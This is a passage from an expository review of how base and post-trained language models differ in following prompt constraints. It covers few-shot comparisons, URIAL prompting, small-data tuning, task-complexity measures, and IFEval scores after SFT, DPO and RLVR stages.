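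The three versions may also have differed in how much they reasoned before acting. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 out of 1 without reasoning and 0.976 with a low level of reasoning on a separate task, listing words that fit a rule. If GPT-5.1 reasoned less than the other two versions on ContractBench, some of its drop might be due to that setting rather than a lost skill.

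Wang and colleagues also tested whether feedback could help a model comply after it had failed. They had GPT-5.1 retry 42 of its failed runs with either no hint, a note naming the type of error it had made, or a note naming a wrong type. It succeeded 6 times with no hint, 8 times with the correct note and 5 times with the wrong one. They present the difference between the two notes as a useful training signal, but it is only three runs and could easily be chance.

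### The same few-shot prompt for both models

A few-shot prompt can make the comparison between base and instruct models fairer, because its examples set a pattern of questions followed by answers that the base model can continue.

Chen and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Each of 240 test items contained a list of 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". The model had to list every word that fitted the rule. The prompts for both versions included the same three worked examples in plain text, with no chat template.

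The researchers scored each list with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of listed words that were correct and the share of correct words that the model listed. The base model averaged 0.384 and the instruct model 0.382. Their scores were also close when they judged one word at a time, at 0.521 and 0.499.

This task is much closer to a prompt constraint than a general knowledge test is, because the rule determines exactly which words the output may contain. At 7B, the base model could apply these rules about as well as the instruct model once examples had shown it the format. This supports the elicitation form of the training explanation, in which instruction tuning brings out an ability the base model already has.

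Both models listed too many words, but the base model listed more. Items had 4.89 correct words on average, while the base model listed 8.50 words and the instruct model 6.78. F1 gives partial credit for such lists, while a strict compliance check would accept only the exact set. With its own chat template, the instruct model listed 5.49 words and scored slightly higher, at 0.417.

The base model also often failed to stop after answering and invented another list and rule, copying the pattern of the examples. Chen and colleagues cut the output at the first invented example before scoring it, so the base model's score doesn't reflect this failure.

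The base and instruct versions tied, but both scored fairly low, and larger instruct models did better on this task. With a different prompt, the instruct models' F1 rose from 0.259 at 3B to 0.405 at 7B and 0.475 at 14B, then barely changed, reaching 0.483 at 72B. Chen and colleagues tested only one base model, so we don't know whether base models would improve in the same way, or whether the two versions would score differently at larger sizes.

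### How the gap changes with size

Pinier and colleagues compared seven matched pairs of base and instruct models, ranging from 3B to 72B parameters. They mainly studied whether parts of language models resemble human brain activity, but they also published each model's score on a pattern-completion task. Each prompt gives seven words arranged in a pattern such as AAABAAA, followed by four possible answers, and the model has to choose the word that comes next.

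For every model, the prompt contained three solved examples of the same pattern in plain text, with no instructions or chat template. An answer counted as correct only if the right word was the model's most probable next token. The table shows the percentage of 200 items each model answered correctly.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.0 | 39.5 | −11.5 |
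| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 59.5 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5 | 77.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.5 | 25.0 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.5 | 75.0 | +22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5 | 77.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.0 | 87.5 | +33.5 |

With 200 items, differences of 3 to 5 points could easily be due to chance. The larger differences suggest that post-training helped big models more than small ones. From the smallest to the largest model, the gain from post-training grows by 18.5 points for Llama and 38.0 points for Qwen.

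But the Qwen gap doesn't grow smoothly. It almost disappears at 32B and is largest at 72B, because the base model's score falls by 20 points between those sizes. The 72B base model may have had more trouble with the answer format, since a larger model of the same generation is unlikely to be so much worse at recognizing patterns. Format made a large difference for the 8B Llama base model, which in a separate test got 91.5% of these patterns right when it could write the next word, but only 62.5% when it had to choose from four options. Pinier and colleagues describe their results as descriptive comparisons, not as isolated effects of size or training.

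In mathematics, the gap between base and instruct models mostly shrank with size. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruct models from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The table gives some of the results on Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, as the percentage solved.

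| Model | Base | Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 29.0 | 67.2 | +38.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 | 86.2 | +14.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | +5.4 |
| Kimi-K2 (1 trillion) | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.4 |

For Llama, the interaction between post-training and model size is −31.0 points from 3B to 70B, compared with +18.5 for similar Llama models in the pattern task. So we can't say whether post-training helps larger models more or less without specifying the task.

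Some of the shrinkage is probably a ceiling effect. A base model that already solves 94% of the problems leaves little room for improvement, as with the sentiment task in the InstructGPT experiment. Training recipes can also differ between sizes. The 3B Llama instruct model outscored the 70B one, and size alone is unlikely to explain that.

A more serious problem is that Munjal and colleagues generated the two sets of answers differently. For base models, they started each attempt with a different one of the most probable first tokens, then always took the most probable next token. For instruct models, they sampled repeatedly at random. The first method ensures that the base models' attempts differ from the start, which is a considerable advantage when only one of 20 has to be right. The study therefore compares different search methods as well as different models.

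This could help explain the surprising results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Without worked examples, the 70B Llama base model solved 90.8% of the problems and the instruct model solved 58.1%. With eight examples in the prompt, the base model solved 95.4% and the instruct model 91.5%. Munjal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that instruct models depend on examples, but their design can't rule out that the instruct model's 20 attempts were too alike.

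The measured gap also depends on the program that checks the answers. With a different checker, the gap for Qwen3-14B on Math-500 fell from 10.8 points to 0.8, mostly because it marked more of the instruct model's answers correct.

Without worked examples, six of the eight base models did better than their instruct versions on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. Two of those six results look doubtful because the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories. This is very unlikely for two different models and may be a copying error.

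These studies are better evidence of whether a model can find the right answer than of whether it meets requirements on form. For compliance, they serve mainly as a warning that large base models can have most of the ability a task needs, and that post-training can raise or lower measured performance depending on the prompt and how researchers generate or check the answers.

### Blending base and instruct weights

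A matched pair shows what happens with no post-training and with all of it. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, looked at what happens in between, using a method called partial adaptation. Each parameter of the blended model takes a value between its value in the base model and its value in the instruct model:

θ(λ) = θ_base + λ(θ_instruct − θ_base)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and λ for the strength of the post-training. λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the instruct model, and λ = 0.5 gives a model halfway between them. The architecture and parameter count stay the same, and no further training is needed.

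Irsoy and colleagues found that, across several model families and sizes, weakening post-training improved results on a benchmark of classic language tasks with worked examples in the prompt. It also made the models worse at following instructions on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the quality of responses to ordinary requests.

If post-training makes a model worse at learning from examples but better at following instructions, the few-shot comparisons above will tend to favour the base model. The tie between the two 7B Qwen models could then reflect a loss in one skill and a gain in the other. Few-shot prompts allow a fair comparison of the two versions on the underlying task, but they can hide the benefit that matters most to a user who gives an instruction and no examples.

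Partial adaptation also strengthens the case that post-training affects instruction following independently of size, because models follow instructions less well as researchers reduce the adaptation strength, λ. However, setting λ to 0.5 is not equivalent to training on half the tuning data, and the resulting model may differ from any that ordinary training would produce.

AlpacaEval also measures compliance only indirectly, as the labelers' preferences did in the InstructGPT experiment. Running IFEval on the same blends would directly measure how well they follow constraints. Repeating it at several sizes would show whether larger models need a smaller share of the post-training change to start complying.

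## Getting base models to comply with prompts or very little training

Comparing matched base and post-trained models shows what post-training adds, but developers use so much of it that the comparison reveals little about how much a base model needs in order to comply with prompts. Another approach is to give the base model only a better prompt or a few hundred training examples and measure how much of the gap in compliance closes.

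Prompting and further training leave the number of parameters fixed. If either makes a base model comply, however much training it takes, a network of that size must be capable of complying, so lack of capacity can't explain the earlier failures. A small intervention also gives evidence about where the ability came from. A prompt changes none of the parameters, and three worked examples are far too few to teach a model French or algebra. If the model uses those skills after seeing the examples, it must have learned them in pretraining, and the prompt only elicited them. If compliance takes a great deal of training, post-training has probably created part of the ability.

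Failures are harder to interpret. If a prompt or a little training fails to make a base model comply, that doesn't prove the model is too small, because a better prompt might work. Even a model large enough to comply may do so less often than a larger one.

### Three examples in the prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that goes before the user's request. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with sample answers. One question asks for common types of renewable energy, and another asks how a detective could get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answers first address the question, then usually give a numbered list, and end with a short summary.

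The researchers tried URIAL on the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 rated the responses to 800 ordinary requests on several qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average helpfulness scores. "Template only" means that the prompt marked where the answer should go but contained no examples.

| Model | Base, template only | Base with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
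|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Mistral-7B | not tested | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

The URIAL prompt raised the 7B base model's score by 1.17 points, while moving from 7B to 70B without the prompt added only 0.65. The 7B model with URIAL therefore scored higher than the 70B model without it. By this measure, limited capacity accounted for less than half of the gap between the 7B base model and a helpful assistant.

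However, the style of the examples mattered more than having examples at all. With ordinary examples that had plain, brief answers, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.32. Much of URIAL's gain therefore came from imitating a kind of answer that GPT-4 rates highly. These scores don't measure whether the model could leave out the numbered list and summary when a user asks for one plain sentence.

The same researchers also compared the base and tuned models token by token. They took answers written by the tuned Llama-2-7B and, at each position, gave the base model the question and the answer so far. The base model's most probable next token matched the tuned model's choice at 77.7% of positions, and that choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Many of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". The differences shrank as the answer went on.

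These figures overstate how close the base model is to complying by itself. At every step it was continuing the tuned model's partial answer, which is a strong cue for what to write next. A single token can also decide whether an output meets a constraint. One comma breaks a ban on commas, and two paragraphs become three if the model starts a new line instead of stopping. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak engine might pick the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

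### How far prompting goes

URIAL looked less impressive when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to a request and a follow-up from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for four of their nine pairs.

| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, base with URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
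|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The base model with URIAL beat the tuned version on the first answer in only two of the nine pairs, both from the original URIAL study. It lost on the second answer in all nine.

From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the tuned 70B model's first-answer score rose by 1.59 points, while the base model with URIAL gained only 0.10. URIAL had matched the tuned Llama-2-70B partly because that model's post-training was weaker than what came a year later. The tuned 8B Llama 3 model also scored higher than GPT-4's base model with URIAL. Good post-training must therefore add something that three examples don't, even when a more capable base model is given those examples. Ouyang and colleagues had found much the same with GPT-3,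 where labelers preferred the post-trained model to the one with a few-shot prompt.

Some of the gap on follow-up requests came from the prompt, because each of URIAL's examples stopped after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second question and answer to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

Adding examples from a high-quality instruction dataset improved first-answer scores until the prompt contained between 10 and 30 of them, after which scores levelled off. Choosing the examples carefully worked better. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept one that scored well, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples chosen the same way raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. However, they chose the examples using MT-Bench's own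 questions, so some of this improvement may not carry over to other requests.

The same examples were also used to fine-tune the models. For Mistral-7B, prompting and fine-tuning with up to 50 examples worked about equally well for the first answer. With more examples, fine-tuning worked better. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting worked better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt.

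The results were quite different for the second answers, which responded to follow-up questions. None of the examples contained a follow-up question, but training on more examples still improved these answers. Putting more examples in the prompt made them worse, eventually worse than with no examples. A small amount of training can therefore teach something more general than the same examples do in a prompt.

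### Sampling settings and the content of the examples

A surprisingly large part of a base model's score depends on how the software picks tokens. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) ∝ exp(z / T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the software samples from the model's own distribution, and as T approaches 0 it always picks the most probable token. URIAL's researchers had used a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that the model has already written. Zhao and colleagues found that with those settings and no examples, the base Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on its first answers, and URIAL raised this only to 7.00. The base model did much worse at high temperatures, while the tuned model scored about the same at every setting.

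A little training could have a large effect if a base model already gives most of its probability to a reasonable answer but leaves some for other kinds of text. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of taking the response off course. The chance of a 300-token response staying on course is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If tuning reduces the risk to 0.1% per token, that chance rises to about 74%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small change in the probabilities can transform the output without the model learning any new skill.

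Zhao and colleagues then altered the examples to find out which parts mattered. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with URIAL's three. It scored 6.83 when the examples contained only answers, without the questions. Showing what an answer looks like apparently helped the model much more than showing how answers relate to questions.

Pairing each example question with its own answer still mattered. When the researchers used six examples and moved each answer to the next question, the score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, presumably because the base model had picked up the prompt's pattern of answers unrelated to their questions.

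### Few-shot base models and tuned models on the same tasks

If examples and instruction tuning both bring out existing abilities, a base model with examples should succeed at roughly the same tasks as a tuned model without them. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about "emergent abilities", which appear in large language models but not in small ones. It suggests that these abilities come from in-context learning, which is using information in the prompt to do a task, and that instruction tuning lets a model do this without worked examples.

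Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) develop this idea in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that a language model solves tasks by extrapolating from its training data, and that the prompt directs it to the relevant part. A base model needs examples for this, while a tuned model can work from the request. When they gave the base version of Llama 3 70B the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", it answered 12, having inferred from the two examples that it should add one to each sum. Their position paper relies mostly on other people's experiments, including those in Lu and colleagues' paper, which shares an author with this one.

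Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested the prediction directly with the Llama 2 models they had tuned on FLAN tasks, and also ran the comparison on Mistral-7B. The table gives some of the scores for the 13B Llama model, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Base, no examples | Base with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| SocialIQA (social situations; chance is 33) | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
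| CommonGen (sentences from given words) | 7.2 | 41.8 | 43.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (chance is 14) | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| SNLI (inference; chance is 33) | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

On GSM8K, the same 13B model solved almost none of the problems when given only the question, and more than half when also given examples. Instruction tuning on data that didn't include GSM8K had a similar effect. Neither method helped the model track shuffled objects, so both seem to elicit abilities the model already has.

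CommonGen is the closest of these tasks to a prompt constraint, because the model has to write a sentence that uses a given set of words. Examples and tuning again worked about equally well. The score measures overlap with reference sentences, not whether the required words appear, but a sentence that omits them will usually score lower.

SNLI is an exception to the pattern, because examples barely improved the score while tuning more than doubled it. SNLI was part of the tuning data, so the model may have learned the task then. Bigoulaeva and colleagues allow for this when they conclude that a tuned model's abilities follow those of its base model but are also influenced by the tuning data.

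They base that conclusion on a statistically significant rank correlation between the scores of the two kinds of model. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence, because some tasks are harder than others for almost any model and the scoring methods differ between tasks, so even unrelated models would show some correlation. The individual scores are stronger evidence.

All of these tests rely on the base model's ability to learn from a prompt, which may depend on size. If a small model can't use the examples, we can't tell from its failure whether it could comply after some training.

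### A thousand training examples

A small amount of training can teach even a small model to follow a simple format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a version of T5 with 770 million parameters on one example from each of 756 tasks, then tested it on classification tasks that were not in the training data. Training raised the share of its answers that were among the permitted labels, such as "yes" and "no", from 27% to 97%.

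One example per task came to several hundred examples in total, which is still a tiny amount of training. The result measures compliance with a constraint directly, which most research in this area doesn't. A model with less than 0.5% as many parameters as GPT-3 had enough capacity to choose from a list of permitted answers almost every time.

The model had not become much better at choosing the right label. Accuracy rose from 13% to 43%, but picking a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%. Following the format was therefore almost completely separate from solving the task, and it took much less training.

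In a further test, Kung and Peng replaced the description of each classification task with a list of its labels, and removed the description for free-text tasks. Models trained this way did nearly as well on new tasks as models trained on the full descriptions. LLaMA-7B's classification accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 59.2% with full descriptions. Some of what the models learned may have been narrow, such as copying a label from the prompt, so we can't assume that the same training would help a model write exactly two paragraphs.

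*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023; a different team from IFEval's) studied a much wider range of requests with a larger model. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while post-training teaches it which format to use with people, out of the many it already knows. If that is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for post-training.

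"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65B LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites, mainly Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the other 250 themselves in a consistent style. They added a special token to mark the end of each turn.

The researchers checked the responses to 50 test prompts by hand, and 44 met the prompt's requirements. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 76% to 94%. Most of the prompts resembled something in the training data, so the researchers also collected 20 that didn't, and the responses to 16 of those met the requirements.

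In a separate comparison, people tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of a 65B Alpaca model, which the researchers had tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples. The quality of the examples evidently mattered more than the number. But Zhou and colleagues didn't compare LIMA with the untuned LLaMA model, so their results show how well a model tuned on 1,000 examples can perform, but not how much the tuning improved it. The requirements were also just whatever each prompt asked for, and LIMA might have done less well on a strict test of length or format.

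### Training on answers without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues used the LIMA data to find out which parts of instruction tuning are necessary. They tuned Llama-2-7B in the usual way, on instructions with their responses, and compared other versions of the model with this one on AlpacaEval, where an equally good model would win 50% of the time. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time.

Response tuning removes the instructions and trains the base model on the responses alone. The model learns to write like an assistant without being shown which instruction each response belongs to. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of comparisons, so most of the benefit of instruction tuning remained. The results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining.

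In Hewitt and colleagues' response-ranking test, the base Llama-2-7B matched instructions with their proper responses about as well as the tuned version did, which may explain why response tuning works. Suppose that, after some instruction, the proper response has a relative probability of 4, a response to a different instruction 1, and a continuation with another question 100. The model will usually write the question. If response tuning makes all answers 100 times more probable, the values become 400, 100 and 100, and the proper response is now the most likely. The base model already preferred the proper response to the other answer by 4 to 1, so tuning didn't have to teach it which was right. Real tuning won't raise every answer by the same factor, but the explanation seems plausible.

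Hewitt and colleagues then trained the base model on one narrow kind of task at a time. The table shows how often each version of Llama-2-7B beat the instruction-tuned model on ordinary requests.

| Training data | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7 |
| Poems | 22.9 |
| Python code | 16.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 |
| Chess games | 2.1 |

The model trained on poems didn't answer every request with a poem. Asked how US states got their names, it gave an ordinary explanation. The model trained on chess was the exception, responding to almost everything with a list of chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games open so predictably that once the first move has become very probable, the rest of a game follows.

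The last experiment used no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities at each step:

- make the end of the response gradually more likely as it gets longer
- raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens, such as "I" and "should", by fixed amounts
- penalize tokens that the response already contains

The rules add up to a score r for each token, and the adjusted probability is

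p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × exp(r)

A score of 2 therefore multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4. With these rules, the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, and removing the rule about ending the response lowered it most, to 10.4%.

None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the model can't have learned anything about instructions from them. Any connection between the request and the answer must have come from pretraining. The rules also fit Zhao and colleagues' results, in which a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty were enough to get fairly good answers from a base model.

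Even so, a win rate of 24.4% is well short of 50%, and the instruction-tuned opponent had been trained on only about 1,000 examples. The base model's 2.4% may also be unusually low because Hewitt and colleagues put every request in a chat template, which a base model is unlikely to have seen. The second rule was meant partly to stop the model from repeating pieces of that template.

More importantly, these win rates don't measure whether a response meets an explicit constraint, so a relevant answer will easily beat a rambling continuation even if it is too long. Response tuning trains a model on responses without the requests, so the model gets no practice at adapting the form of its answers to a request. Training on narrow tasks also introduced habits that could break constraints. The model trained on recipes began its answer about US states with a hyphen, as if starting a list of ingredients,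 and the model trained on mathematics often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number.

### Measuring how much a model needs to be told

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put prompts and training on a single scale, and they used IFEval, so their results do concern explicit constraints. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that performs it to a given standard:

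C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the required score and P is a program that can use a model with weights θ. The weights don't count towards the program's length. A short program is enough if the model can nearly do the task already, but the program will be longer if it has to supply something important that the model lacks.

A program might add a prompt to each request, fine-tune the model on a set of stored examples, or attach a small set of extra weights. The program's length is the size of its code plus the compressed prompt, examples or weights. No method can find the shortest program in every case, so the researchers tried many approaches and recorded the shortest program they found. Shorter ones may exist, so the reported lengths are upper limits.

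IFEval has no training set, so one was built from about 15,000 prompts with the kind of constraints IFEval uses. A 32B model wrote ten responses to each prompt. Keeping only the responses that passed an automatic check left 37,000 training examples.

Olmo3-7B scored at most 26.6% on IFEval when training started from random weights, and many of those passes were presumably accidental. The best score was 68.5% when training started from the pretrained model. Both networks had the same architecture and number of parameters, so having 7 billion parameters is not enough on its own, and the 42-point difference came from what the model had learned in pretraining.

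To reach 68.5%, the pretrained model needed a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. That is much smaller than the model's weights, which are roughly 14 gigabytes, but far larger than a prompt like URIAL. With programs of 100,000 bits, still more than enough for URIAL, the pretrained models scored well below their best. Prompts that do well when a judge rates general quality may therefore not be enough to make a model meet constraints reliably.

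School mathematics needed a much smaller program. One of 4,358 bits, most of it code, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, where none of the pretrained models scored above 29.6% without help. A few words in the prompt can show a model how to set out the answer to a mathematics problem, but IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and a base model may need to see examples of many of them.

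After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits barely changed the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to access. They acknowledge that the models' post-training included data made for IFEval, so short programs may be enough partly because the models had trained for this test.

### Eliciting an ability or creating one

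Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that performance often keeps improving with more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss criticism from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, who wrote *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), and from Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These critics take the hypothesis to mean that if a model already has the knowledge and abilities for a task, training on a few examples should bring it to its best performance. On many tasks this doesn't happen, so they consider the hypothesis incomplete.

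Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the required score. A short program may be enough for a good score, but the last few points take much more information. For instance, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and even their largest programs did little better. Their version of the hypothesis is only that a pretrained model can reach fairly high performance on many difficult tasks with a fairly short program.

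This reply accepts the critics' evidence and makes the hypothesis more modest. The hypothesis also becomes harder to refute, because the researchers deliberately don't specify how high a score or how short a program they mean. The measurements are still useful because they show how much each additional bit improves performance, not just whether a capability can be elicited.

For constraints, the curve for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, supports the critics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get the pretrained version to score at most 49.6% on IFEval, even after training it on examples made for the purpose, while the post-trained version scored 70.5%. The data made for IFEval in its post-training may account for some of that difference, but the rest suggests that full post-training taught the model something that prompts or very little training couldn't bring out.

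A 3B model is large enough to score well above 49.6%. The post-trained model has the same number of parameters and scored 21 points higher, slightly above the best result from the pretrained Olmo3-7B.

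## Which training stage improves compliance: instruction tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning

Post-training usually combines several stages, so its total effect doesn't show which stage makes a model follow constraints. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred InstructGPT after PPO to the version trained only with SFT, but the labelers were judging overall quality. The developers of some newer open models have published IFEval scores for the same model after each stage.

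Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing a constraint check has given the most consistent gains in compliance on top of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The effect of preference training varies much more. The effect of every stage depends heavily on whether the training data contain constraints.

### What each stage teaches about constraints

SFT shows the model responses that meet the constraints, but doesn't mark which tokens matter for meeting them. If a 300-word answer contains no commas because the prompt banned them, the model has to learn that connection from many such examples. SFT also gives the model no feedback on its own mistakes.

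Preference training compares responses. RLHF does this through a reward model, while DPO trains directly on pairs by minimising

−log σ(β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)])

Here y₊ is the preferred response to prompt x and y₋ is the rejected one. π is a response's probability under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under the model before this stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Whether this teaches compliance depends on why raters preferred that response. If raters like detailed answers, some pairs will teach the model to exceed a word limit.

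Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. The model writes a response, and the program rewards it if the response passes the check. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes response i more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if Aᵢ is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 responses comply and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Aᵢ is then about +1.73 for each compliant response and about −0.58 for each of the others. If all 16 fail, every reward is equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. RLVR therefore works only where the model already complies some of the time, or where the program gives partial credit.

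### Scores after each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the same stages in the same order to its own base models. At each size, it produced Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Its reinforcement learning also included ordinary chat requests, with a language model judging the responses. The table gives IFEval scores after each stage.

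| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 83.7 | 82.3 | 93.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores of all seven models, by between 0.6 and 12.3 points. The smallest gains could be noise, because Ettinger and colleagues found that IFEval scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points when they repeated a test. The Think models' gains of more than 11 points are far too large to be noise.

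DPO raised the smallest Tülu model's score by 8.3 points but lowered the scores of both Think models. Ettinger and colleagues write that precise instruction following improves across the stages, but the two Think models' drops don't match that.

The content of the preference data may explain some of the difference. Lambert and colleagues' DPO data included about 65,000 prompts that combined an ordinary instruction with constraints of the types IFEval tests. For the Olmo Think models, the preferred response to each prompt came from a 32B Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6B Qwen3 model. The 32B model scored 87.4 on IFEval and the 0.6B model scored 62.3, so the preferred responses probably met constraints more often. But when Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of the 7B Olmo Think model on these pairs, its IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2, even though its average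 over ten benchmarks rose from 70.3 to 72.9.

These preference data came from language models, so the results don't directly test RLHF with human raters. InstructGPT remains the closer test of that.

The stage-by-stage scores also begin after SFT, so they don't measure the effect of SFT itself. Ettinger and colleagues provide some evidence of that effect from experiments with different data mixtures. They tuned an earlier OLMo 2 checkpoint on 100,000 reasoning examples, and it scored 35.7 on IFEval. Adding up to 100,000 constraint-following examples raised the score to 70.4, compared with 48.8 for ordinary chat data and 40.9 for safety data. In similar experiments with models that answer directly, constraint examples raised the score from 61.7 to 74.1, and mathematics examples lowered it to 54.0.

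Two models trained with SFT can therefore differ by more than 30 points because of the examples they were trained on. Another language model wrote the responses in the constraint data, and Ettinger and colleagues also used a checking program here, keeping only the responses that passed. Unlike in RLVR, the model imitates these compliant answers instead of learning from its own attempts.

### Whether the order of stages matters

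A gain measured after one sequence of training stages might differ after another. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by training the 7B Think model with DPO, RLVR or both after SFT, in runs separate from the one that produced the released model.

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| With DPO | 75.9 | 82.3 |

RLVR added 4.9 points without DPO and 6.4 points after it. The extra gain offset most of the loss from DPO, leaving the two final models 0.5 points apart. Each score comes from one run, so that difference means little.

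Earlier stages mattered more in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied a 4B model on mathematics and science. The model scored 38.5% after RLVR, but fell to 28.4% after further training to match a larger model's token probabilities on its own responses. A version that had received only a short round of SFT started lower but improved to about 35% with the same training. The study didn't measure constraints, but its results are a good reason not to assume that a stage would add the same gain to any model.

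### DPO and RLVR on the same constraints

The Tülu and Olmo developers used different data in each stage, so their results don't show whether RLVR works better or just had more suitable data. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison by training the 8B Tülu 3 model with either DPO or GRPO on the same prompts and constraints, and using the same programs to check the responses.

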